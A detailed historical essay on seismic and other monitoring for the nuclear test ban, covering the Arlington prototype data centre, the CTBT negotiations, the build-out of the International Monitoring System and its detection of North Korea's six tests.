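The prototype centre had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year, or about $150 million over five years at that rate. The United States paid for the centre and for many of the links from stations around the world. Other governments paid for their own stations, national centres and experts. Participation was voluntary, so no country was required to contribute money.

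This made the test depend heavily on the United States. ARPA ran the centre, and a change in its priorities could have ended the project, much as its change of plan in 1976 had shrunk the large Norwegian array. An American contractor, SAIC, wrote most of the software. The US Air Force's monitoring centre used the same software for its own work and combined the shared data with secret data. The United States was partly paying for something it needed anyway, which probably made its support more reliable.

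The other countries had some protection against American control. Visitors from more than 30 countries helped to develop, run or evaluate the centre, and about ten foreign specialists worked there for longer periods alongside the American staff. The GSE supervised the test through working groups on planning, operations and evaluation, and gave the evaluation to experts who were not running the system. Participants could also obtain the original recordings. The group wanted the centre to document all its methods fully enough for a national centre to reproduce its results. In 1996 the documentation was about 1,000 pages long and still incomplete. Probably only the better-equipped national centres could have reproduced the results.

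Having one centre also meant that a single failure could stop the bulletin. Because of a database failure in May 1995, there was no bulletin for the 8th to the 14th. By January 1996 the centre was more robust, and produced its bulletins on schedule even when snowstorms shut down the Washington area. In its 1996 report, the group still asked for more backup equipment and better data security at every level, including a way for stations to "sign" their data so that nobody could alter it unnoticed.

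### Results and evaluation

Apart from the lost week in 1995, the centre produced a bulletin for every day until February 2000. The bulletins contain 99,212 events, or about 53 a day. Nearly all the work was on natural earthquakes and industrial blasts, so the experts had plenty of practice but few nuclear explosions to test themselves on.

The Conference on Disarmament report concluded that one centre of this size could collect, analyse and distribute the data a treaty would require. It also found that the eight primary stations that recorded the most events were all arrays. The experts were less satisfied with the estimates of depth and magnitude, especially *Ms*, and with the accuracy of locations. Meeting the goal of locating events to within 1,000 square kilometres in all continental areas required much more calibration. National centres could have helped by supplying wave speeds for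 their own regions, but very few had done so.

In the following years, the prototype centre worked on calibration. Bondár, North and Beall (1999) found that uneven rock made waves arrive at many stations from a direction slightly different from that of their source. They measured these errors and worked out corrections, which improved the grouping of signals into events and the events' estimated locations. The centre began using the corrections in early 1998.

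The GSE was assessing a system it had designed, so other seismologists' response is useful evidence. The US National Earthquake Information Center and the International Seismological Centre, which compile the standard earthquake catalogues, both used data from Arlington. According to North and Stead, from 1995 onwards the American catalogue contained many more events with a measured magnitude. Some were newly found, and others were known events for which only Arlington had a magnitude. The International Seismological Centre reported that it was finding fewer events that nobody had listed before, particularly in the southern oceans.

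The National Research Council panel also warned that the bulletin would not be a definitive record of the world's earthquakes, because many observations arrived too late for the two-day deadline. It urged the organisers to give researchers access to the data, which the plans at the time did not clearly provide for. The centre opened a public website in January 1995.

### The move to Vienna

The GSE met for the last time in August 1996, while GSETT-3 was still running. It recommended that the test continue until the treaty's Preparatory Commission, the body that would build the IMS, could take over the work and pay for it. On 1 October the participants changed the network to match the treaty's list of stations as closely as they could. Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug (1996) report that the array on Spitsbergen, which the treaty lists as auxiliary, switched that day from sending data continuously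 to sending it on request.

The CTBTO Preparatory Commission started work in 1997, and its budget for that year included a communications line between Arlington and Vienna. On 20 February 2000 the new International Data Centre in Vienna took over the daily bulletin. The United States donated the software in a series of releases that continued until early 2002. Three analysts stayed in Arlington in the meantime to test improvements on live data before they were installed in Vienna.

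Many of the people moved to Vienna too. Console notes that analysts and engineers who trained in Arlington later supported the work there. One of them, NORSAR's chief analyst Bernt Hokland, spent eight months at the prototype centre in 1995. He joined the Vienna organisation in 1998 and was a lead analyst there for seven years.

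## What the treaty negotiators took from the seismologists, 1994–1996

Negotiations on the CTBT opened in January 1994, after the politics of testing had changed quickly. Only three years earlier, 118 members of the Limited Test Ban Treaty had met to consider extending it to underground tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opposed the extension. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, this was partly because France and China were still outside the treaty.

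The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and Russia continued the halt after the Cold War. France suspended its own tests in April 1992. Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, describes how the United States followed that autumn against its president's wishes. Senators who wanted a test ban added a nine-month halt on testing to a spending bill that also included money for several states important in the coming election, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. His successor, Bill Clinton, extended the halt indefinitely in July 1993. Clinton's government had argued mainly about whether American warheads needed more tests to stay safe and reliable. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, listened to the weapons laboratories and decided that the warheads did not need more tests.

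There was also a deadline, because in 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, had to decide whether to extend it, and many wanted a test ban in return. On 10 August 1993 the CD agreed to negotiate one. In the full mandate, which the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) reprints, it told the negotiators to take the GSE's work into account.

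### From the experts' stations to the treaty's

When GSE members presented their plan for GSETT-3 in March 1994, the negotiators saw that they could use its data centre almost unchanged in the treaty's organisation and save a good deal of money. They still had to decide how small an explosion the network should detect, a question to which the GSE had never had an answer.

Peter Marshall, a British seismologist, led the technical work on this. He came from Blacknest, the monitoring branch of Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, and had belonged to the GSE since 1976. His experts drew up six possible networks, four to detect explosions of 1 kiloton and the others for 5 kilotons and 100 tons. Johnson credits him with explaining what each option meant for policy, so that delegations with few scientists could understand the choice. The negotiators settled on 1 kiloton. Some worried that the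 nuclear powers would treat this figure as permission for smaller tests, and Marshall had to stress that it was only a basis for designing the network.

The diplomats decided separately what the treaty would ban. In 1995 the nuclear powers were still discussing which small tests to exempt. The Acronym Institute reports that the United States wanted to allow explosions equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, Russia at least 10 tons, and France 100 to 300 tons. In June France announced that it would resume testing, which caused protests around the world. A panel of independent scientists advised the US government that tests below 1 kiloton would do little for the safety of its warheads. In August France and the United States accepted a ban without exemptions, and the others later followed. The treaty therefore bans nuclear explosions of any size, while its monitoring network was designed around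 1 kiloton. The scientists expected the network to detect many smaller explosions too, but no global network could detect them all.

In late 1994 the negotiators formed an expert group on the treaty's network, the International Monitoring System (IMS). Marshall chaired it, and many of its members came from the GSE. The negotiators took most of the 50 primary seismic stations from those already running in GSETT-3. They asked the GSE for a list of auxiliary stations. It proposed 128, and by late 1995 Marshall thought he had agreement on 119 of them. Most of the final 120 had not taken part in GSETT-3, so the GSE had tested the idea of an auxiliary network much more thoroughly than the stations themselves.

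Ringdal and colleagues, two of whom sat in the expert group for Norway, recount how the last of the 120 stations was chosen. China asked for another underwater listening station, north of Norway. Russia would not accept it, and other countries did not want to reopen a network they had already agreed on. Marshall called a break. The Norwegians consulted their colleagues at NORSAR, then offered a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen. Sound from an explosion in the sea turns into seismic waves when it hits a steep shore, so a seismometer on an island can record it. New Zealand had already recorded French tests this way on Rarotonga. The new station would monitor the ocean, as China wanted, but would count as seismic, leaving the underwater network unchanged. Everyone accepted. The compromise depended on the Norwegians knowing a technical fact that few diplomats would have known, and on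 a government willing to host the station.

In January 1996 Russia asked for more stations at the nuclear powers' test sites. Its complaint was technically reasonable, since the Nordic arrays monitored Novaya Zemlya more closely than any station monitored Nevada. Johnson adds that the zero limit had made Russia more concerned about very small tests at existing sites. China objected to closer monitoring of its site at Lop Nor. The nuclear powers settled this by exchanging stations. A new primary array at Mina, 250 kilometres from the Nevada site, replaced a primary station in California, which became auxiliary. In Kazakhstan, Makanchi, near the Chinese border, became a primary station and Aktyubinsk, far to the west, became auxiliary. These exchanges kept the number of primary stations at 50 and did not require China to agree to anything on its own territory.

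### The other three methods

The negotiators also wanted to cover tests in the air and the oceans, for which they had no equivalent of the GSE. A few countries knew how to detect such explosions but had shared little of this knowledge, so the expert group first had to establish what each method could do.

Experts from two delegations calculated how winds would spread radioactive debris. They aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion within 14 days, and concluded that this would take 70 to 80 stations. Most delegations also wanted the stations to detect radioactive gases such as xenon, which can leak from an underground test even when the rock traps all the solid debris. China thought the benefit too doubtful to justify the cost, but in the final bargaining it accepted gas detectors at 40 of the 80 stations. Russia had proposed fewer stations and three specially equipped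 aircraft to fly to the scene of a suspicious event. It dropped the aircraft as part of the deal over the test sites.

The experts first wanted 16 underwater stations but cut the number to 11 because of the cost. Six use microphones in the sea, and five use seismometers near steep coasts, like the one on Jan Mayen. Another 60 stations record infrasound, the very low sound that remains after the shock wave from an explosion in the air weakens.

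China and Pakistan preferred satellites to infrasound. They also wanted about 60 ground stations to detect the burst of radio energy that a nuclear explosion gives off. Satellites would have been useful for explosions at high altitude or in space, but a system built for the treaty was far too expensive for most delegations. Images available at the time also had limited coverage and detail. Many delegations thought that countries with their own satellites could supply the information when it mattered. Lightning would have caused many false alarms in the radio detectors. China suggested software to distinguish lightning from explosions, but other experts doubted that it would work. The negotiators left out both methods, and China and Pakistan then accepted infrasound.

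| Type of station | Number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Waves in rock, sent continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Waves in rock, sent on request |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles, and gases at 40 stations |
| Total | 321 | |

Sixteen laboratories analyse samples from the radionuclide stations when necessary. The treaty lists all these facilities and provides for changes to the methods and networks once it is in force. Until then, the basic design remains that of the mid-1990s. A panel at the CTBTO's *Treaty Verification Regime across the Generations* (2025) discussed whether newer technology could improve it.

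### Who decides what an event was

The GSE had let each government judge whether an event was an explosion, but the negotiators could have changed this. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, the agency's own staff make the assessment. Some non-aligned countries wanted the new data centre to announce any violation it found.

Most delegations disagreed. They thought that accusing a country of breaking the treaty was a political act that governments should answer for. Governments may also have evidence that the centre does not, such as satellite images. The other side argued on grounds of equality, because a country with few seismologists can receive all the data and still have to take another country's word for what they mean.

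The negotiators soon agreed to leave the verdict to the member states, but they argued into 1996 about how much help the centre should give them. The United States wanted the centre only to process the data and list the events, saying that any further interpretation would take over the members' job. Ralph Alewine, the American who coordinated this part of the talks, presented the option closest to his government's position as the cheapest. Other delegations pointed out that it was cheapest only for the organisation, since every country would have to pay for its own analysis.

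The scale of the work supports their objection. At the prototype centre's rate, the bulletin would list more than 19,000 events a year. A government without a national institute like NORSAR could not review that many. Germany broke with the United States and argued that the centre's staff should do the first sorting once for everybody.

In May 1996 the Americans accepted a compromise. The centre screens out events that look natural, using standard criteria, and can also filter the data by criteria that a country has chosen. It gives technical help to members that ask. Someone still has to judge the remaining events, and Ringdal and colleagues expect this to be especially difficult for developing countries. They also think a government will need its own experts to make a convincing case for an inspection.

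### The rules for inspections

Inspections had not been part of the GSE's work, and the negotiators argued about them until August 1996. They disagreed mainly over who could send inspectors into a country, and on what evidence. They had little trouble with the science. Their experts' list of what to look for, including aftershocks, craters and leaking gas, was much like the one the Conference of Experts had drawn up in 1958.

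Under the treaty, an Executive Council of 51 members, elected from six regions, decides whether to hold an inspection. The United States wanted inspections to be easy to start, because aftershocks die away and xenon disappears within weeks. China feared that the United States and its allies would use them for spying. Israel usually sided with the Americans, but on this it was closer to China because it did not want its neighbours to demand access to its nuclear facility at Dimona.

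A draft of May 1996 required a simple majority of the 51-member Executive Council, or 26 votes, to approve an inspection. China wanted two-thirds, or 34 votes, and said it would not sign otherwise. In August China and the United States settled on 30, so 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. The inspectors must reach the site within a week of the request and can search at most 1,000 square kilometres. They normally have up to 60 days, which the council can extend by 70. Drilling for radioactive samples requires a separate vote, and the inspected country may shield sensitive places unrelated to the treaty.

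China also objected to the use of intelligence as evidence for an inspection. The United States had insisted on allowing it, pointing out that international inspectors had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. The treaty allows a government to use its own technical information, such as satellite images, if it obtained the information in line with international law. The negotiators understood this condition to exclude espionage.

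### The list of 44 states

The rule for bringing the treaty into force caused the most damage. At first many delegations expected to copy the rule in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which required 65 ratifications from any countries. But by 1996 that convention was close to entering into force without the United States and Russia, which had the largest stocks of chemical weapons. Britain, Russia and China wanted to make sure that a test ban would bind all five recognised nuclear powers, as well as India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes outside the NPT.

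Naming only these eight was awkward, because it might seem to recognise the last three as nuclear powers. The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, therefore set the condition indirectly in his draft of 28 May, under which the treaty would enter into force when the 37 countries due to host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory had ratified it. Scientists in the negotiations warned him not to tie the network to this dispute. On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the IMS. The treaty's station total still includes four that were to be in India, but their country and position are listed as "to be determined".

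Ramaker then switched to a list of the 44 states that took part in the CD as members on 18 June 1996 and that the IAEA listed as having nuclear power or research reactors. All 44 must ratify, so any one of them can block the treaty.

India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming within a fixed period, and said that a test ban without this commitment would preserve their lead. It also rejected a rule that kept the treaty from taking effect until India ratified it, which it saw as an attempt to force it to join. Ramaker put on record that every country remained free to refuse. When the Americans reopened the text in August to satisfy China about inspections, India was furious because nobody had been willing to reopen it for India.

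Johnson thinks China, Russia and Britain would have accepted a looser rule. One weak piece of evidence is a former American official's recollection of a Russian memo proposing that the five nuclear powers sign a treaty among themselves. The precedents are more persuasive. The NPT entered into force in 1970 without France and China, and both joined in 1992. A country also has less reason to hurry if a treaty can't take effect without it. The Chemical Weapons Convention could start without the United States, and Clinton used the approaching date to press the Senate, which approved the convention in April 1997.

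India refused to let the CD adopt the treaty. With Iran's support, it also blocked the committee's report, even though Ramaker had already removed the treaty text from it. On 22 August, in the middle of a speech of thanks, the Belgian ambassador asked for the text to become an official CD document, and the president agreed before anyone could object. Australia then took the document to the UN General Assembly in New York, which decides by majority. The assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Aust, Asada and colleagues, 2008) lists Bhutan, India and Libya as voting against, and Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania as abstaining. India's ambassador said her country would never sign, "not now, nor later".

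### How much difference the experts made

Johnson writes that non-nuclear and non-aligned states had pressed for the GSE in 1976 partly to answer the claim that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests. By the 1990s this claim was much less convincing. She attributes the change to better relations between the great powers, and also to technical progress and joint work by American and Soviet scientists. The GSE's 18 years of preparation may therefore not be enough to explain the treaty.

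But the timing of the negotiations fits the politics much better than the science. Seismologists could monitor tests well by the late 1960s, and the GSE had a design in 1978, yet governments did not negotiate until they had stopped testing for other reasons. Confidence in monitoring also came from outside the GSE. When China tested on 5 October 1993, VERTIC, a small British organisation, located the explosion with public satellite images and seismic data on laptops, and published the details within hours. China first called it an earthquake and admitted the test the next day. The GSE probably helped remove one argument against a ban, but governments that did not want one had other arguments.

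The group's work may have shortened the talks, because the negotiators had a list of stations to start from and did not have to invent a seismic network or a data centre. Even so, they spent much of 1994 going back to first principles, although they already knew most of the technical facts. Their draft at the end of that year had more than a thousand pairs of brackets around disputed words. Some nuclear powers did not want to finish before 1996 in any case. The longest disputes were about exemptions, inspections and entry into force, which seismologists could not settle.

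Nobody had spent 18 years preparing the other three methods, but by the end of 1995 the experts had broadly agreed on networks for them too, at about the same time as the seismic one. This suggests that seismology did not determine how long the talks took. The comparison is rough, because underground tests are the hardest to monitor and the most disputed. The experts on the other methods could also borrow the GSE's plan for a data centre, and had a chairman who had spent two decades in the group.

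The GSE's influence is clearest in the treaty's monitoring system. Early in the talks, Australia, Mexico and Russia argued that existing stations and each country's own intelligence would be enough, so the treaty could have had a much more limited system. The American delegation insisted on a strong system because it expected the Senate to ask for one. Thanks to the GSE, the negotiators could choose a network and a data centre that were already running. The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, and its opponents again cited doubts about verification.

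## Building the monitoring system and its record on North Korea, 1996–2017

The Preparatory Commission that was to build the IMS opened its secretariat in Vienna on 17 March 1997, with nine people and almost no furniture. By the end of the year it had 95 staff from 45 countries. In a history of the secretariat's first 15 years, the CTBTO (2013) admits that the treaty's negotiators had clearly underestimated the job. The founders expected the treaty to enter into force within a couple of years and initially planned to finish the network in three.

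Governments supervised the technical work through Working Group B, a committee of experts from the countries that had signed the treaty. Ola Dahlman, who had led the GSE since 1983, chaired it. Frode Ringdal, the GSE's scientific secretary, led one of the working group's tasks until 2016. At first most of the expertise was in this group and the national institutes that supported it, and the secretariat only gradually acquired its own.

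The seismic work began with methods and software from Arlington, but gas detection had no such head start. The negotiators had asked for xenon detectors at 40 stations when only one automatic system was close to ready. In 1999 the Commission began testing four systems, from the United States, Russia, Sweden and France, side by side in a German laboratory. The secretariat did not certify the first gas system until 2010.

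The system was also awkward to build because the treaty was not in force. Many of the station coordinates in the treaty were wrong, and nobody could amend them. Working Group B therefore examined the technical case for each new position, and the Commission approved the change. Formal agreements with host countries took so long that the secretariat often sent its engineers in with only an exchange of diplomatic notes in place. Some governments were unsure how to treat a "preparatory" body, which made it harder to reclaim taxes and obtain licences for satellite links.

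The secretariat also limits how long its professional staff may serve. Tóth, who became its head in 2005, writes that in the first round of departures, the secretariat replaced practically everyone who had been there in 1997.

### Certifying the stations

A station formally joins the network when the secretariat certifies it. It must meet the technical specifications for its type and protect its data so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, as the GSE had wanted in 1996. It must also send the data to Vienna without interruption over the treaty's communications network. If the operator later moves the station or replaces its equipment, the secretariat may have to check it again.

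The first three stations were certified on 28 July 2000. They were Yellowknife in northern Canada, NORSAR's large array in Norway, and Mina in Nevada, which had entered the treaty's list through the exchange of stations in 1996. Ringdal and colleagues describe the Norwegian array as the first of all 337 facilities to be certified.

Annual certifications peaked at 41 in 2004 and then slowed. By the beginning of 2012 the total was 270. It reached 286 at the end of 2016, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2016* (2017), and 303 by November 2021. In November 2026 the network was still about 90 per cent complete.

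Some governments sped up the early work by building stations themselves and deducting the cost from their later contributions. This committed the host country to finishing the stations, but it left the network with different makes of equipment, which are harder to maintain.

The remaining stations are taking a long time to complete, for political and practical reasons. The secretariat certified its first station in China only in December 2016, and the early plans had included stations in countries that have still not signed the treaty. The infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica, certified on 5 October 2026, illustrates the practical difficulties. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026) describes how the university's engineers shipped about 8 tons of equipment there and installed it in 20 days. The station has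 to be online at least 98 per cent of the time, but fuel is hard to deliver, so it runs on solar panels and batteries and uses half as much power as other stations.

A certified station can also break down. The last of the 11 underwater stations, off the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean, was in place in 2016, but the network did not have full underwater coverage until July 2026, after a repair announced in the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

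The system has officially been in "provisional operation" all this time. In November 2002 the Commission relaxed its performance requirements for stations and allowed the data centre a more flexible schedule for its bulletins. This freed staff to develop software and train analysts, but meant the system did not routinely work to the treaty's deadlines.

Governments have paid for the monitoring system for nearly 30 years although the treaty is not in force, probably in part because the data have other uses. The stations contribute to tsunami warnings. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, they tracked the radioactive release around the world for three months and found traces of it in 1,600 samples. Funding for the national centres has been less secure. The Norwegian foreign ministry cut NORSAR's funding for many years, and restored it to about the 1999 level in real terms only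 shortly before 2021.

### Putting events in the right place

To predict when a wave should reach each station, the location program uses a table of standard travel times. The table is calculated as if a wave's speed depended only on its depth, but speed also varies from place to place. P waves usually cross old, cold rock faster than the table predicts, and hot, young rock more slowly.

Suppose that an event occurs halfway between two stations and that its P waves travel at about 8 kilometres a second. Because of the rock along the way, they reach the western station 2.5 seconds early and the eastern one 2.5 seconds late, so signals that should have arrived together arrive 5 seconds apart. That gap corresponds to a 40-kilometre difference in distance from the two stations, so the computer places the event 20 kilometres too far west. If inspectors centred their 1,000-square-kilometre search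 area, a circle 18 kilometres in radius, on the calculated position, the true site would be outside it.

Adding stations averages out random errors in timing, so the ellipse around the calculated position shrinks. But if the new stations lie in the same directions as the old ones, their signals cross the same rock and have the same bias, so the smaller ellipse may not contain the true location.

Calibration corrects this bias. If the signal of a past explosion at a known position reached a station 2.5 seconds earlier than the table predicted, analysts can add 2.5 seconds to later arrivals there from the same area. Where there are no past explosions at known positions, seismologists estimate the corrections from what they know about the rock. The most useful data are the exact times and positions of past explosions, which often only the country that set them off has.

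International cooperation was therefore especially valuable. In 1999 Ringdal started a joint effort to calibrate the IMS, and NORSAR hosted workshops in Oslo in each of five years, with specialists from about 20 countries. Ringdal and colleagues call the results essential to calibrating the seismic network, though Ringdal is assessing an effort he led.

New explosions also helped calibrate the stations. In 1999 engineers set off 100 tonnes of conventional explosive in a tunnel at the old Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, and the secretariat used the explosion for a practice inspection. The 12 participants, who included Americans, Russians and Chinese, were not told where the explosion had taken place.

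### The tests of 1998

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, when the secretariat was just over a year old. It was installing its first software from Arlington and could not process data in real time when India tested on 11 May. But the stations had recorded that test, so the staff in Vienna later retrieved the data and used them to practise. No IMS station detected the two small tests that India announced on 13 May.

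A live feed from 63 stations reached Vienna on 15 May, four days after the first Indian test. When Pakistan tested on 28 May, the new computers used signals from 27 primary stations to make a reasonable first estimate of the location. They used signals from 23 for the Pakistani test of 30 May. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the head of the secretariat, said the tests caused "utmost concern" but that any political response was up to the member states.

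### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea carried out six announced tests between 2006 and 2017, all at the same site. The areas in the table are the analysts' reviewed estimates, and the times are for the first automatic results.

| Date | Magnitude | Stations | First results | Area (km²) | Radioactive gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | Under 2 hours | 880 | Found after two weeks |
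| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | 90 minutes | 265 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | Just over an hour | 181 | Found after 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.85 | 77 | About an hour | 214 | Inconclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | Over 100 | Shortly afterwards | – | None reported |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 134 | About an hour | 109 | None |

The monitoring network was only about 60 per cent complete when North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. The first automatic result placed the explosion within an ellipse of 2,389 square kilometres, too large for an inspection. Analysts then reviewed the recordings and added data from auxiliary stations, which reduced the ellipse to 880 square kilometres.

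They could also compare the explosion with a shallow magnitude 3.9 earthquake that struck within 80 kilometres of the test site on 16 April 2002. The array at Wonju in South Korea recorded both. As expected, the explosion had a sharper P wave and weaker S and Lg waves. Because both sets of waves travelled from nearly the same place to the same station, little of the difference is due to their path or the instrument.

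The analysts issued their reviewed bulletin on 11 October, within the treaty's deadline. The test was one of more than a hundred events on 9 October that they had to review, and the secretariat had to take staff off other work to finish in time. The CTBTO itself said the result was valid only for an exceptional case. The test therefore showed that the data centre could meet the deadline in a crisis, but gave much less evidence that it could do so every day.

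Three years later, in 2009, more stations were working. According to the CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009), even the first automatic location ellipse covered 860 square kilometres, small enough for an inspection. The CTBTO's *Homing in on the event* (2009) reports that by 29 May analysts had data from 61 stations and knew the position to within about 10 kilometres.

The CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) attributes the rising number of detections both to new stations and to stronger explosions. The IMS had 89 seismic stations in 2006, 130 in 2009 and 160 in 2013. About a quarter of them detected the 2006 test, nearly half detected the 2009 test and almost 60 per cent detected the 2013 test. Adding stations alone should have left the proportion about the same, so much of the improvement came from the larger explosions.

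The January 2016 test is a better guide to the network itself, because it was almost as strong as the 2013 test. Its ellipse was slightly larger, at 214 square kilometres. However, the CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) lists 77 stations that had contributed within about two days, while the 2013 count was made three days after that test.

The CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) reports that more than 100 stations were contributing by that month and that the secretariat briefed member states eight hours after the explosion. A year later, the largest test produced signals at 41 primary stations, 90 auxiliary stations, two underwater stations and one infrasound station. At the time, 42 primary stations had been certified, so almost the whole primary network recorded the test.

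A small ellipse is useful only if the explosion was inside it. A researcher's web page, core-man's *North Korea Nuclear Tests*, lists positions that seismologists published in 2018. The CTBTO's first-day position for 2009 is a little under 3 kilometres from theirs, and its position for 2013, reprinted in Scoop's *CTBTO Detects Radioactivity Consistent with Nuclear Test*, is about 3 kilometres from theirs. Both differences are well within the stated uncertainty. The 2018 positions are also estimates, and the comparison covers only one site, but it shows no sign of an error that would send inspectors to the wrong place.

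The yields are much less certain. For the 2009 test, the formula for hard rock gives about 1.2 kilotons, but the 2018 study estimated 7.7, plus or minus 2. Depth probably explains part of the gap, because deep burial weakens the signal and the study puts the device 690 metres down, deeper than the formula assumes for so small a test. For the 2017 test, NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017) gives 250 kilotons, with large uncertainty, while the formula gives about 160.

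All this information went to governments, which had to decide for themselves what had happened. In 2009 the first automatic data were available to more than 1,100 users in 110 countries. The Norwegian parliament had instructed its government to act as if the treaty were in force, so NORSAR gave the foreign ministry its own assessment of each test, with details that the secretariat may not provide. The secretariat has nevertheless done more in public than list events. In January 2016 it called the event a "man-made explosion" and left open only whether it was nuclear.

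### Looking for radioactive gas

Only radioactive traces can answer that last question. After a well-sealed underground test, this usually means xenon, which does not react with the rock.

In 2006 only ten xenon detectors were running, all of them in test mode. Two weeks after the explosion, the one at Yellowknife, 7,500 kilometres away, registered an unusually high level of xenon-133. The staff used weather data to trace the air backwards and found that the gas could have come from the test site.

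By 2009 there were 22 gas detectors, some in countries close to North Korea. The secretariat calculated that if the explosion had released gas, it should reach stations in Japan, Russia and the Philippines between 1 and 3 June. The network was much better than in 2006, but none of these stations found any gas, presumably because it had stayed in the mountain.

The monitoring system detected no radioactive xenon from the third test for almost two months. Then, on 8 and 9 April 2013, the station at Takasaki in Japan detected two forms together, xenon-133 and xenon-131m. The CTBTO (2013) also reported lower levels at Ussuriysk in Russia. Half of any xenon-133 decays in about 5 days and half of any xenon-131m in about 12, so the ratio between them changes steadily, and scientists can use it to work out when the nuclear reaction took place. JAEA's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear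 test ban by North Korea*, from Japan's atomic energy agency, describes this calculation, and the CTBTO found the ratio consistent with a nuclear explosion in February.

In *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014) concluded that the site must have released gas more than once. Each release contained about 1 to 10 per cent of the xenon that a 10-kiloton explosion would produce. They could not tell whether the bomb had used uranium or plutonium.

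Xenon also comes from nuclear reactors and from factories that make medical isotopes, so a high reading alone does not prove that a test took place. After the test of January 2016, several stations measured levels that could have come from the test or from elsewhere, and the CTBTO called the evidence inconclusive. In October 2017 the detector at Ussuriysk again registered a few high values, which CTBTO staff analysed (Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues, 2018). In an April 2018 update to *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), the CTBTO stated that it had detected no radioactivity from the September test.

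The network found convincing gas evidence for two of the six tests, and none for the largest. This caused little trouble, because North Korea announced every test. If a government denied a test and the gas stayed underground, only an on-site inspection could prove what had happened. Gas may remain detectable near the explosion for four to six months if some of it seeps out.

The treaty does not allow inspections until it enters into force, so the Commission gave them less money and staff than the stations and the data centre. It has still held practice inspections. In 2008 almost 200 people spent several weeks at a remote camp near Semipalatinsk with 50 tonnes of equipment. The mock inspectors covered more than 4,700 kilometres on the ground, and evaluators recorded nearly 900 observations about what to improve. The Commission held a second large exercise in Jordan in 2014.

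### How small an explosion the network can detect

The negotiators had designed the network for explosions of 1 kiloton, which in hard rock should produce a signal of magnitude 4.45. The first North Korean test had a magnitude of 4.1, so its signal was less than half as strong. The 2018 study put the test's yield at 0.48 kilotons. Thirteen primary stations detected it, more than the three needed to locate an event, even though the network was far from complete. In this region, the system had therefore exceeded its design goal by 2006.

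The test does not show how much further below 1 kiloton the network can detect explosions. In the late 1990s, its threshold at Novaya Zemlya was magnitude 3.2 to 3.4, which corresponds to a well-coupled explosion of about 55 to 90 tons, less than a tenth of the goal. But that site is close to the sensitive Nordic arrays, and thresholds are probably higher in the southern oceans, where stations are far apart and many are on islands where surf constantly shakes the ground.

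The 2017 test also showed, by chance, that the system could detect a small event soon after a large one. Eight and a half minutes after the explosion, the automatic system detected a second event at almost the same place. It was 2.0 magnitude units smaller, which means its signal was a hundred times weaker, and it arrived while the ground at many stations was probably still moving from the first. The CTBTO soon ruled out another explosion and later found that the signal was consistent with the collapse of the cavity the bomb had left. At magnitude 4.1, the second event was about as strong as the 2006 test. A tester hoping to hide a small explosion in the waves of a large earthquake would have to make its signal much weaker than that, for example by decoupling.

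## Stalled ratification and disputes over very small tests, 1999–2026

In October 1999, nine months before the secretariat certified its first station, the US Senate rejected the treaty. Only 48 of the 100 senators voted to ratify it, short of the required two-thirds majority. The vote followed hurried committee hearings and three days of debate in the full Senate. In a 2013 article arguing for ratification, Corden lists the senators' main concerns. They doubted that American warheads would stay reliable without tests and that anyone could verify the treaty. They also worried about what a country might gain by cheating successfully, and some saw little value in the treaty as arms control. A better monitoring network could have eased the worries about verification and cheating, but not the doubts about whether warheads would stay reliable.

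President Clinton's administration asked John Shalikashvili, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to review the objections to the treaty. He asked the National Academy of Sciences for a technical study, which came out in 2002. By then George W. Bush was president, and his administration did not ask the Senate to reconsider. Barack Obama's administration said it would, and commissioned an update of the study, which the National Research Council published in 2012. But the administration never brought the treaty back to a vote.

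The 2012 committee concluded that the United States could maintain its warheads without tests if it kept paying for the necessary staff and laboratories. It also found that monitoring had become much better than the 2002 panel had foreseen. A country testing in a cavity would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep the risk of detection by the IMS and other open networks down to 10 per cent. If each test has an independent 10 per cent chance of detection, a series of five has a 41 per cent chance of being detected at least once. The committee thought that Russia or China would need several tests of more than a kiloton before they could trust a really new type of strategic weapon. Its case did not depend on detecting every explosion, because it judged that tests small enough to hide were too small to threaten the United States in ways the country could not counter.

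Corden observes that the standard for "effective" verification has kept moving towards smaller explosions as the instruments have improved. It is reasonable for critics to ask about small tests, because those are the only ones a cheat could hide once monitors can detect large ones. But critics may also have raised the standard partly to keep it from being met.

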